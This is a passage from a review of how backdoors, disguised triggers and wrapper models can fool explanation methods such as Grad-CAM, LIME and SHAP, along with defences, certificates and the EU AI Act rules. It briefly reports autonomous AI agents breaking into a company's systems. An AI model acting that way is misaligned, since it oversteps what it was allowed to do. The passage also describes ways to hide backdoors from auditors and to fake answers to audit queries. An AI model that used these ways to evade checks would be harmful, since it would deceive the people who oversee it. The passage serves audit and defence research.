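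The disguise also defeated SentiNet, an automatic detector that cuts out the region Grad-CAM highlights and pastes it onto clean images. If the pasted region changes how the classifier labels those images, it probably contains a trigger. SentiNet's measurements separated triggered from clean images with at least 97% accuracy for an ordinary backdoor, but no more than 66.4% for the disguised one. Guessing would give 50%. The heatmap no longer covered the trigger, so SentiNet cut out the wrong part of the image.

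Noppel and colleagues repeated the red-herring attack on an Android malware detector, which analyzes lists of app features instead of images. The trigger was ten web addresses, which an attacker can add to an app without affecting how it works. Every malicious app with the trigger passed as harmless, and the ten features ranked most important in its explanation almost perfectly matched the innocent ones the researchers had chosen.

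Baniecki and Biecek describe work by Viering and colleagues, who altered a network to produce false Grad-CAM heatmaps but left a backdoor that restores the original heatmaps when an image contains a trigger. A dishonest supplier could presumably put that trigger in its demonstration images so that the original heatmaps appear.

### A hospital tests 500 clean images

Suppose a hospital is considering a skin-lesion classifier. Staff run it on 500 photographs of former patients with known diagnoses. It gets about 460 right and its heatmaps all cover the lesions, so the hospital buys it.

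Suppose someone at the supplier had planted a fully disguised backdoor. The trigger is a small printed square on the skin beside the lesion, and it makes the classifier label any lesion "benign". None of the 500 photographs contains the square, so the backdoor never takes effect. If the backdoored classifier behaves exactly like a clean one on images without the trigger, the hospital gets the same 500 labels and the same 500 heatmaps from either. These results can't change the hospital's estimate of whether there is a backdoor, because they are equally likely with and without one.

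Planting a backdoor also slightly changes the classifier's behaviour on clean images. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 91.2%, which on a test of 500 photographs would mean a drop from about 460 correct answers to 456. But the choice of photographs alone would typically shift the total by about six, and the hospital has no version without the backdoor for comparison.

If 500 randomly chosen photographs produce no absurd heatmaps, the hospital can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of similar photographs would. But the trigger might not appear in any patient's photograph until the attacker uses it, so testing 5,000 photographs would not help find it, though it would measure ordinary performance more precisely. The hospital can't find the trigger by guessing either, because a patch of 4 by 4 colour pixels can take about $10^{115}$ forms, although patches resembling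 the trigger might also work.

The test is still worth running because it would catch poor accuracy and expose a classifier retrained to highlight the edges of every picture, but it doesn't check for backdoors.

Someone other than the model's supplier can also add a backdoor. *BAPLe++* (2026) studies backdoors in medical foundation models, large models that developers adapt to particular tasks. A developer can adapt one with a learned prompt, a small addition to the model's input that leaves its parameters unchanged. An attacker could offer to train the prompt as a service, or publish a backdoored one in a public repository such as Hugging Face. The attack is designed to pass standard validation, which uses only clean data. A hospital that compared the model's parameters with the official version would find no difference, because the backdoor is in the prompt.

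An attacker would still have to get the trigger into a patient's image, by placing it in front of the camera or editing the file. A backdoor is therefore better suited to a few chosen cases, such as an insurance examination, than to harming patients at random.

### A wrapper that recognises LIME and SHAP

Many audits use LIME and SHAP to explain a model's decisions. Both methods create artificial variations of a case, record the model's output for each and estimate how much each feature contributed to the decision. Neither requires access to the model's internals, which makes both attractive to outside auditors.

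But the artificial cases often look artificial. LIME might take a 34-year-old defendant with two convictions and ask about someone aged 31.7 with 2.6 convictions. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used this difference to build a wrapper around a biased model $f$. The wrapper contains a detector that separates real cases from artificial ones, and an innocent model $\psi$ that ignores race and sex:

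$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real case} \\ \psi(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a probe} \end{cases}$$

Real people get the biased decision, while the explainer mostly studies the innocent model.

The researchers tested the wrapper on three tabular datasets and no images. COMPAS covers 6,172 defendants in Florida, Communities and Crime covers 1,994 American communities, and German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. The biased models based every decision on race or, for the loans, on sex. The table shows how often the wrapper made explanations rank a harmless feature as most important instead of race or sex.

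| Data | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Real decisions that stayed biased (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

For one defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the attack. Afterwards race had a weight of 0, and an irrelevant feature that the researchers had invented had a weight of 0.42.

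SHAP was harder to fool. When the innocent model used two irrelevant features instead of one, race dropped from first place in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities. In the communities data, the wrapper also misclassified at least a quarter of the real cases as probes (last column) and gave them the innocent model's answer, so the system discriminated in fewer cases than the supplier intended.

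Similar wrappers might work on image classifiers, since LIME explains an image by hiding patches of it, and a picture full of grey patches is easy to recognise. Slack and colleagues didn't test this. A wrapper would be less useful against Grad-CAM, because an auditor who can run Grad-CAM has access to the network and may notice the extra software.

Auditors can also look for the wrapper's effects. A detection method by Carmichael and Scheirer checks whether a model behaves differently on real cases and probes. Kumar and Kasyap (2026), in *Crushing the Evidence*, found that the method flagged wrappers on all four tables they tested. They then built an attack without a wrapper by planting a backdoor and, during training, penalising the network whenever its score was sensitive to small changes in the trigger features. The network learned to respond to the trigger while the explainer, integrated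 gradients, attributed its output to other features. The trigger changed the label in 90% to 100% of cases but received an importance score below 0.02, compared with 0.34 to 2.58 for an ordinary backdoor's trigger.

This attack matters because Kumar and Kasyap gave the auditor the network's full parameters and gradients. However, it is easier to detect than they suggest. The detection method also missed ordinary backdoors, so evading it is weak evidence of stealth. Accuracy on clean data fell by six percentage points on COMPAS and nine on German Credit. On COMPAS the trigger was the entry "African-American" in the race column, so an auditor could have exposed it by changing that entry and running the model again.

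### Explanations from a party with opposed interests

All of these attacks take deliberate effort. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that a supplier may not need to attack anything. It distinguishes cooperative situations, such as a developer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining to an applicant why it refused a loan. The bank has an interest in giving an explanation that the applicant can't contest.

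Their argument depends on how much freedom the bank has in producing an explanation. A complicated model's decision has no single true reason for an explainer to report. The bank can choose the model, the explainer, the explainer's settings and the set of people the applicant is compared with. On a diabetes dataset, two quite different models agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP explained the same prediction differently for each. On breast cancer data, SHAP explanations for a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those for a classifier trained on random labels.

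The bank may also have many valid explanations to choose from. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have altered the decision, such as 10,000 euros more income. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 of these for each person in the German Credit data, and the bank could pick the least embarrassing one. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method of scoring features can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable requirements, so better explainers will not completely remove the bank's freedom to choose.

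Bordt and colleagues then consider an examiner who wants to check whether the explanations have anything to do with the model's decisions. She needs to query the model to do this, but if she can query it, she can test its decisions directly and ignore the explanations.

Bordt and colleagues' argument is strong for loans but needs some adjustment for medical images. They deal with tabular data, where an applicant has no independent way to judge whether "low income" was the real reason for a decision. A dermatologist can at least see whether a heatmap covers the lesion. Bordt and colleagues also count medical diagnosis as cooperative "to a degree", because a company building skin-cancer software would work closely with doctors. That is fair when everyone is trying to improve the product, but a supplier trying to win a contract may prefer not to reveal weaknesses. If an intruder has planted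 a backdoor, the supplier's good intentions don't make the explanations any more reliable.

Bordt and colleagues suggest that inherently interpretable models might escape much of their criticism, but they knew of no research on attacking such models. *Birds look like cars* (2025) has since shown that at least one kind, the prototype network, is vulnerable. Prototype networks explain a label by pointing to similar parts of stored example images. The researchers planted backdoors in four prototype network designs, using bird photographs and medical images, and either concealed the trigger or made the explanation contradict the prediction.

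### What an auditor needs access to

One reply to Bordt and colleagues is to let auditors run their own explainers. This prevents a supplier from choosing a flattering method and helps against attacks that target a single explainer. Noppel and colleagues' backdoors generally didn't carry over to other explainers, and wrappers built for LIME didn't carry over to SHAP. But, as with altered images, an attacker could target several explainers at once. Noppel and colleagues left such attacks to future work.

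Independent explainers can also mislead when nobody has tampered with the model. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a vendor who chooses how to encode the data before training, for example by grouping racial categories. The auditor can run SHAP on any case but can't change the encoding. The vendor searches for an encoding that lowers the rank of race in SHAP's results, so SHAP understates the role of race even when an honest auditor runs an unaltered version.

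A hospital worried about bias can also test outcomes, comparing the classifier's accuracy between groups without looking at a heatmap. Suppose the classifier detects 90% of melanomas on lighter skin and 70% on darker skin. With 50 melanomas in each group, the hospital would expect to see 45 and 35 detected, a difference that chance would rarely produce. With ten in each group, it would expect nine and seven, which could easily be due to chance. Outcome tests therefore need many cases, and images of melanomas on darker skin may be hard to collect.

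The supplier can interfere with outcome tests too. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) points out that fairness scores depend on the sample, so a supplier who provides the sample can manipulate the result. According to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), platforms can also change a model's outputs to make it appear fair. A hospital can avoid much of this by testing the installed product with its own images. These tests still won't find a backdoor unless an image contains the trigger.

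Heo and colleagues thought a regulator could not detect their manipulation without the original model or its training data, which owners rarely disclose. Noppel and colleagues noticed that their backdoors changed the model's parameters more than ordinary backdoors did. This might help an auditor who has a clean copy of the model, though they warn that it is no guarantee. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) proposes a defence against such backdoors that works on the network itself. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that a supplier can make an unfair model look fair, even when its predictions are public, if auditors rely on after-the-fact explanations instead of inspecting the model. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that several detection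 methods exist but that none can rule out this kind of deception in general.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much internal access helps an auditor. In one experiment, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different case, chosen to have the opposite label and similar confidence. The auditor trains a small neural network to recognise such answers, using examples from about 1,050 other models.

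An auditor who saw only the model's labels did no better than guessing (an AUC of about 0.50), regardless of the number of queries or the size of the detector. Access to the model's raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding the layer nearest the input raised it by a further 0.05, to an average of only about 0.69. Auditors with more data did better.

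The results were different for bias. When auditors estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, more queries reduced their error by 0.04 to 0.10 if they had a reasonably large detector, while internal access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Internal access adds little here because the gap is a property of the model's outputs. These figures may not apply to a medical image classifier, since the models tested were small classifiers with five input features and the developer didn't try to fake the internal values. But they suggest that a hospital should ask for more cases if it is worried about bias, and for internal access if it is worried about dishonest answers.

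Auditors may not be able to query the model they are investigating. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation after OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A hospital buying one product would probably have less influence over its supplier, but it can at least query the model it will use.

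## Defences tried against attacks on both the label and the heatmap

Most defences built for heatmaps address explanation-only attacks, in which the label stays right. In their survey, Baniecki and Biecek list 21 works on defence and match each with at most two attacks it might counter. They match only one with the combined attack that Zhang and colleagues tried on skin lesions. That defence uses statistical tests to measure how uncertain each part of a heatmap is. Baniecki and Biecek found no clear defence against backdoors or poisoned data. Researchers have since developed new training methods and mathematical guarantees, but have seldom tested them against attacks on both the label and the heatmap.

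Explanation-only attacks and combined attacks call for opposite remedies. The heatmap should stay where it was under an explanation-only attack, but it should move once a combined attack has changed the label, because an unchanged heatmap hides the change in label.

### Retraining the explainer

Zhang and colleagues tried to make the heatmap move. Their method, adversarial interpretation distillation, works on explainers that developers train, such as the masking model. They attacked each training image with their own combined attack and added this term to the explainer's usual loss:

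$$L_{\text{AID}} = -\,\| g(x) - g(A(x)) \|_1$$

Here $g(x)$ is the heatmap for the original image and $g(A(x))$ is the heatmap for the attacked one. Because of the minus sign, the explainer's loss is lower when the two heatmaps differ.

The researchers first added enough random noise to make the classifier mislabel 3% or 30% of the test images. On the mislabelled images, the retrained explainer's heatmaps changed much more than the ordinary explainer's. The combined attack on the label and heatmap then failed to reproduce the original heatmaps, while the heatmaps for clean images hardly changed. The main drawback is probably the extra computing time, since the developer has to attack the training images as well as train on them.

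The researchers seem to have aimed the attack at the retrained explainer, which would mean they tested it against an attacker who knew about the defence. But they had used the same attack in training, and a different one might work better. The method also leaves the false label in place. A dermatologist who never sees the clean image's heatmap gets a warning only if the altered image's heatmap looks wrong for the lesion.

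### Comparing explainers and filtering images

An image made to fool one explainer rarely fools another, so a product could run several. One approach is to average their heatmaps, which Baniecki and Biecek attribute to Rieger and Hansen. In an example from that work, an attacker controlled one explainer's heatmap, but the average of three others stayed much closer to the original.

Averaging heatmaps from several explainers suits attacks that change only the explanation. When an attack also changes the label, differences between the heatmaps can warn the doctor, and averaging could weaken that warning. Suppose one heatmap stays on the mole while two others drift to the skin beside it. The average still partly covers the mole, and the doctor can't see that the heatmaps differed. Showing them side by side preserves the warning, but heatmaps differ on clean images too, so the developer would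 have to measure the usual difference on similar images and flag only larger ones. Zhang and colleagues left to further work both this kind of detector and an attack on several explainers at once.

Software could instead check whether the heatmap covers the main object. Nur and Sadat (2024), in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, found that such a check can miss even an ordinary attack. They cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 89.94% to 45.50%, yet the overlap between the heatmaps and the objects' outlines barely changed. This seems to conflict with the finding that ordinary attacks visibly displace heatmaps, possibly because Nur and Sadat accepted any wrong label. The classifier could therefore mistake a bird for a similar one while the heatmap stayed on its feathers. Prediction-saliency correlation wouldn't help, because it is calculated over a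 whole set of images and requires their originals.

Feature squeezing simplifies an image and checks whether the classifier's output changes. It detected far fewer attacks after Zhang and colleagues adapted their attacks to it.

### How many alarms are real

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a hospital network processes 1,000,000 images a year and an attacker alters 10 of them. The detector flags 97% of the altered images and 5% of the others. It raises 0.97 × 10 = 9.7 true alarms and 0.05 × 999,990 ≈ 50,000 false ones, so the chance that an alarm is real is

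$$\frac{9.7}{9.7 + 50{,}000} \approx 0.0002$$

or about one in 5,000. Staff would face 137 alarms a day and find a real attack less than once a month.

Catching all 10 attacks instead of 9.7 would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. For one alarm in ten to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.009%. If two such detectors had to agree and their mistakes were independent, there would be about 2,500 false alarms and 9.4 real ones, so one alarm in 270 would be real. But their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because a blurred or unusual image would probably trigger both.

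The hospital can still use the detector if responding to an alarm takes little work. It couldn't open 50,000 security investigations, but it could have a radiologist reread each flagged image without the AI's output. That would add 5% to the number of readings and cover nearly every attacked image. An alarm is also more likely to be correct when there is already reason to suspect tampering. If the hospital estimates from a server log that there is a 1% chance someone tampered with a particular file, an alarm raises that estimate to about 16%.

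### Training the classifier to resist attacks

Grad-CAM and input gradients have no parameters of their own, so a developer must retrain the classifier to change how they behave. The usual method is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the classifier throughout training and teaches it to give the right label anyway.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, added heatmaps to this procedure. Their classifier learns by reducing four losses together:

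$$L = L_{\text{label}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{attack}} + L_{\text{guide}} + L_{\text{blend}}$$

The label loss penalises wrong labels, as in ordinary training. The attack loss grows when an attack changes the classifier's output or its Grad-CAM heatmap. The guide loss compares the heatmap with a reference image marking the regions the classifier should use. The blend loss is computed on a mixture of two images of the same category. It penalises a wrong label or a heatmap that doesn't match the mixture of the two images' heatmaps. It also favours small heatmaps.

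They trained ResNet-50 on eight sets of photographs, four of them from wildlife cameras. Their standard attack could change each pixel by up to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The table shows accuracy under this attack.

| Photographs | Ordinary training | Full method | Full method without the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 38.5% | 98.2% | 97.3% |
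| LabelMe | 4.2% | 55.7% | 55.7% |
| SUN09 | 7.0% | 52.2% | 55.2% |
| VOC2007 | 13.0% | 45.2% | 47.6% |
| Wildlife camera 38 | 9.8% | 54.5% | 54.3% |
| Wildlife camera 43 | 16.4% | 48.3% | 49.6% |
| Wildlife camera 46 | 3.6% | 42.4% | 42.8% |
| Wildlife camera 100 | 12.1% | 55.3% | 62.4% |

On unaltered photographs, the method was at most 1.1 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training, and it took about 16% longer to train. But under attacks that made larger changes, up to 0.04, accuracy on the wildlife photographs fell to around 10–20%.

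The guide contributes almost nothing to this protection. Without it, the classifier did better under attack on five of the eight sets and equally well on a sixth. Chen and colleagues argue that the guide improves the explanations. They tested this by removing the highlighted area and measuring how far the classifier's confidence dropped. A larger drop is better, but the guide increased the drop on only four sets and reduced it on the other four.

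To avoid paying experts to mark the important areas of each photograph, the researchers used a greyscale copy as the guide and treated brighter areas as more important. This could mislead a medical classifier, because in a photograph of a dark mole on pale skin, the healthy skin is brightest. Guides drawn by people worked better, raising accuracy on one unfamiliar set of photographs from 46.6% to 56.8%.

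All the attacks in these tests targeted only the label. The results still bear on combined attacks, because changing the label while controlling the heatmap can't be easier than changing the label alone. A combined attack therefore fails on any image where the defence keeps the label from changing, but the remaining images are still a risk. Chen and colleagues trained the heatmap to stay stable under attack, so a false label might come with a heatmap that changes even less than it would without the defence, but they didn't test this.

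Adversarial training has also worked on bone X-rays. In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) took five networks that others had trained to resist attacks on everyday photographs, and retrained only the last layer of each to recognise fractures. These networks correctly classified 98% to 99% of unaltered X-rays and 69% to 87% of attacked ones, while a standard network fell from 93% to 0%. The robust networks' heatmaps also matched the areas a clinician had marked more closely. The networks differed in design as well as training, so training may not explain the whole gap. These attacks also targeted only the label.

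### Smoothing the network

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, tried to steady the heatmap by changing the network as well as its training. They began with a very simple network of one layer, for which they could prove a limit on how far an input-gradient heatmap $m$ moves when the image changes from $x$ to $x'$:

$$\|m(x') - m(x)\| \;\le\; \max_z |H''(z)| \cdot \|w\|^2 \cdot \|x' - x\|$$

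$\|w\|$ measures the size of the network's weights, and $H''$ is the curvature of its response, or how quickly the slope changes. In a network with half the curvature, the same change to the image can move the heatmap only half as far.

The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, but it suggested a remedy. Bhusal and colleagues added a block near the start of the network and combined it with adversarial training. The block slightly blurs the network's internal grids and adds the result back to the originals. The table gives accuracy on clean images, then on attacked ones.

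| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FMNIST) | 89.9%, 9.5% | 79.9%, 67.7% | 80.3%, 66.8% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 90.9%, 4.8% | 80.5%, 54.3% | 80.8%, 53.9% |
| Ten ImageNet categories | 96.3%, 1.6% | 70.8%, 12.2% | 66.6%, 13.5% |

On the ImageNet photographs, the smoothed network lost 30 percentage points of accuracy on clean images, much more than in the tests by Chen and colleagues, and still mislabelled most attacked images. A loss of that size in the hospital network above would add about 300,000 wrong labels a year to protect 10 images.

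Smoothing made the heatmaps steadier when the researchers added random noise to the images. Another measure compares the change in the heatmap with the change in the network's scores. By this measure, adversarial training made input-gradient heatmaps less stable on all three datasets, and smoothing restored only part of the lost stability. The main experiments included no attack on the heatmap.

### Whether a more trusted heatmap is harder to forge

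Bhusal and colleagues also showed input-gradient heatmaps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The students rated from 1 to 5 whether the explanation gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. They also chose which of three heatmaps for the same image was easiest to understand.

| Training | Sufficiency | Trust | Most comprehensible |
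|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Adversarial training produced nearly all the gain in trust, and smoothing added only 0.06 points. The paper reports very strong statistical significance for every comparison, which is surprising for such a small difference.

The students trusted the ordinary model least, although it was the most accurate on clean images. On both sets of images in the study, it was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the smoothed model. The smoothed model was far harder to attack, but the students could hardly have seen that in a heatmap. They were probably responding to how tidy its heatmaps looked. Some said that the ordinary heatmaps were too noisy and that the smoothed ones matched the object better.

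Nobody seems to have tested whether these heatmaps are also harder to forge. An attacker would find it harder to change the label, and the smoother network might limit how far the heatmap moves. But smoothness could also help the attacker, because Zhang and colleagues needed a smoothed version of the network to steer input-gradient heatmaps, and a network that is already smooth might make that workaround unnecessary.

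A tidy heatmap is also more persuasive when an attacker forges it. *Playing the network backward* (2026), a paper on heatmap methods, warns that sharper or more stable heatmaps may create unwarranted confidence in a classifier that remains brittle or biased. The trust ratings are not evidence of security until someone runs the same combined attack on all three versions of the network.

### Certified limits on heatmap change

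A certificate is a proof that changing an image by less than a certain amount cannot have a particular effect on its label or heatmap. It covers attacks that nobody has invented yet and attackers who know the defence. Its practical value depends on the size of the changes it covers and the effect it rules out.

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) offered an early certificate for the most important pixels in a heatmap, but it guaranteed nothing at the usual settings of the explainer SmoothGrad. In *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (2023), Gu, Weng and colleagues certified CAM heatmaps of German traffic signs by calculating the lowest and highest values that any permitted change could produce at each position. For example, if the top 15 positions can't fall below 5 and the others can't rise above 4, the same 15 will remain the highest.

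For one "no entry" sign, the certificate covered changes of up to 0.0009 per pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this is about a quarter of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so even the smallest edit exceeds the certified limit. When the researchers attacked the heatmap with changes of up to 0.07, only three of its top 15 positions stayed on top.

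*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that works with any explainer. It makes 100 noisy copies of an image, computes a heatmap for each, and records which pixels rank among the most important, for example in the top half. It certifies a pixel as important if the pixel is in this group in significantly more than 75% of the copies, and as unimportant if it is outside the group in significantly more than 75%. It leaves other pixels uncertified. The certificate applies to the heatmap that combines these results, not to the one the explainer would normally show, and the user has to compute 100 heatmaps instead of one.

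The standard guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence for changes up to a total size of 0.10, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so an attacker who changes them all equally can change each by only 0.10/√150,528 ≈ 0.00026 within this limit. The attack in Chen and colleagues' tests could change each value by 0.02, nearly 80 times as much. For individual pixels, the method certified almost nothing for input gradients or integrated gradients. It worked better for explainers that use coarser maps from deep in the network.

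Neither of these certificates rules out a combined attack that keeps the heatmap in place, because a proof that the heatmap can't move doesn't stop an attacker who wants it to stay still. Gu and colleagues note that their bound doesn't protect the label, but that a developer could combine it with a separate certificate that does. A combined attack would then be impossible within the smaller of the two limits.

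De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe a guarantee that links the heatmap to the label. Their software checks each pixel in turn and leaves it unmarked only if it can prove that changing it within a set limit, together with the pixels already cleared, wouldn't alter the label. If a small patch alters the label while staying within that limit, at least one of the pixels it changed must therefore be marked. If they were all unmarked, restoring the original pixels couldn't bring back the right label, but it does. The guarantee doesn't cover patches that change pixels more strongly. The proofs are slow and often time out. In one example with a handwritten digit, the older form of this explanation marked a large part of the image. The 2025 version separates pixels that can change the label from those where the proof timed out.

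In *EnsembleSHAP*, Wang and Jia (2026) give a guarantee against attacks that change the label but preserve the explanation, and they call it the first of its kind. The guarantee applies to a classifier that takes a majority vote over many random parts of the input. A feature's importance is the share of votes for the winning label among the parts that contain that feature.

Suppose an image has four regions, A to D, and the classifier casts one vote for each of the six possible pairs. "Stop sign" gets four votes and "speed limit" gets two, from BC and CD. An attacker who alters only D can't change the votes from AB, AC or BC, but can win by switching AD and BD to "speed limit", which then has four votes. All three pairs containing D now give the false label, compared with two of three for B and C and one of three for A. D gets the highest importance because the attacker could change only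 the votes from pairs that contain it.

Wang and Jia prove a general version of this for attacks that alter a few features. The explanation takes about 0.03 seconds because it reuses the votes, but the classifier may need more than 1,000 votes for each decision. They focus mainly on text, where a feature is a word. For images, the guarantee suits attacks that use stickers or patches better than attacks that add a faint pattern across every pixel.

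### Measures outside the model

Hospitals and manufacturers can also make the image or the model harder for attackers to reach. No experiments seem to have tested these measures against an attack on both the label and the heatmap, so their value is inferred from how the systems work.

A scanner can sign each image with a secret key. The classifier and the viewer check the signature before they use the file, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one pixel. Signing doesn't protect against physical tampering before the image is captured, such as a sticker in front of the lens. Knowing how the scheme works doesn't help an attacker who lacks the key, and an unusual-looking patient can't set off a false alarm. However, hospital software often changes images for legitimate reasons, such as compressing them or removing names. Each program that does this must sign the new version, and an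 intruder who controls one of them could sign an altered X-ray. The system should also sign the label and heatmap together with the image and the model version, so that nobody can attach them to another patient's X-ray.

A signed model file stops an intruder from replacing the classifier during an update. It doesn't expose a backdoor that someone planted earlier, because the manufacturer would sign the backdoored model too. The signature also has to cover everything loaded with the model, including any learned prompt.

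A hospital could withhold the heatmap, so an attacker could forge only the label. This seems likely to do more harm than good if heatmaps help doctors catch ordinary mistakes. Suppose the classifier mislabels 5% of the network's 1,000,000 images a year. If heatmaps help doctors catch one in 1,000 of those errors, they prevent 50 mistakes a year, compared with 10 attacks. Withholding makes more sense where tests have shown that doctors do no better with the heatmap than with the label alone.

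Doctors can also record their own reading before they see the AI's output. This takes up some of the time the software was meant to save, and it rules out using the AI to decide which X-rays a doctor reads first. Recording a reading isn't enough if doctors can change it afterwards. In the mammography trial by Pesapane and colleagues, some radiologists gave up a correct assessment for the AI's wrong one. Sending disagreements to another radiologist, who sees neither answer, would protect the first reading better.

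Cars and home alarms can also check the classifier's output against an independent source. A car can compare a sign with its map, and a home alarm can combine the camera with a contact sensor on the door. The extra equipment costs money and causes false alarms of its own, but the contact sensor can still detect an intruder opening the door when the camera has reported a pet.

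## Legal requirements for medical devices, vehicles and connected products

As of December 2026, none of the main rules for these products expressly requires explanations to resist attacks. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, because its cybersecurity article mentions adversarial examples. But the wording fits attacks that produce a false label much better than attacks that produce a false heatmap. Most medical devices also don't have to comply until August 2028, and the article doesn't apply directly to cars.

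### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The Act's strictest requirements cover "high-risk" systems. They fall mainly on the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) and less on the deployer (such as a hospital that uses it).

In the European Commission's current online text, *Article 13* requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists explainability techniques among the practices that can help a provider comply, but Article 13 doesn't require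 a heatmap.

*Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. They can interpret the output using "the interpretation tools and methods available", which would include a heatmap, but the article sets no standard for how reliable those tools must be. A dermatologist could follow the article carefully and still accept a false label from a combined attack, because the screen would show no anomaly.

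*Article 15* requires a high-risk system to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples, which the article describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article doesn't specify how strong an attack the system must withstand or how often it must do so. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, providers should run and document stress tests and cybersecurity tests, and can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

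Finally, *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only systems in the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and excludes those for critical infrastructure. A skin-cancer classifier is normally high-risk because it is a medical device, not because of Annex III, so the patients it assesses don't have this right. Systems that sort emergency patients are an exception because Annex III lists them. The right also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one, which AlgoSoc takes to mean mainly the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. But the GDPR provision concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so it probably wouldn't cover most AI-assisted diagnoses by doctors.

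Austria's Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the right takes effect, and lawmakers didn't change the article in 2026. But they postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until December 2027, so it is unclear how much effect the right has before then.

### Whether a heatmap is an "output"

Article 15 protects a system's outputs, so whether it covers heatmaps depends largely on whether a heatmap counts as an output. The software produces the heatmap and a doctor may act on it, which is a good argument that it counts. But Article 13 refers to information "relevant to explain its output", which suggests that an explanation is separate from the output. An attack that changes only the explanation also leaves the label correct, so a provider could argue that the model made no mistake and that the altered image was not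 an adversarial example.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2024) interprets the Act as requiring resilience against "performance disruptions" and identifies shortcomings in the provisions. Under this interpretation, a provider could probably comply by showing that its labels are robust to attack, unless it also presented the heatmap's quality as part of the system's performance.

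The table applies Article 15 to the main attacks. These are interpretations, not rulings.

| Attack | Does Article 15 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Combined attack | Yes, because the label is false. The article doesn't separately address the heatmap. |
| Explanation-only attack | Unclear, for the reasons above. |
| Backdoor that an outsider plants in training data or a pre-trained model | Yes, as poisoning, at least if it changes the label. |
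| Supplier retrains its own model to show harmless heatmaps | Probably not, because the supplier isn't an unauthorised third party. |

The supplier in the last row could still break Article 13, which requires correct instructions. The instructions are false if they say the heatmap shows what influenced the diagnosis but the supplier has trained the model so that it doesn't.

### Medical devices in the European Union

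Section A of the AI Act's *Annex I*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the EU's medical device regulations. An AI system covered by Section A is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment before sale, as most diagnostic software does.

The requirements for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The change is now law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026.

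A company that sells the first unit of a model before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. A classifier launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on the market for years without anyone testing it under Article 15, while an identical product launched that September would have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

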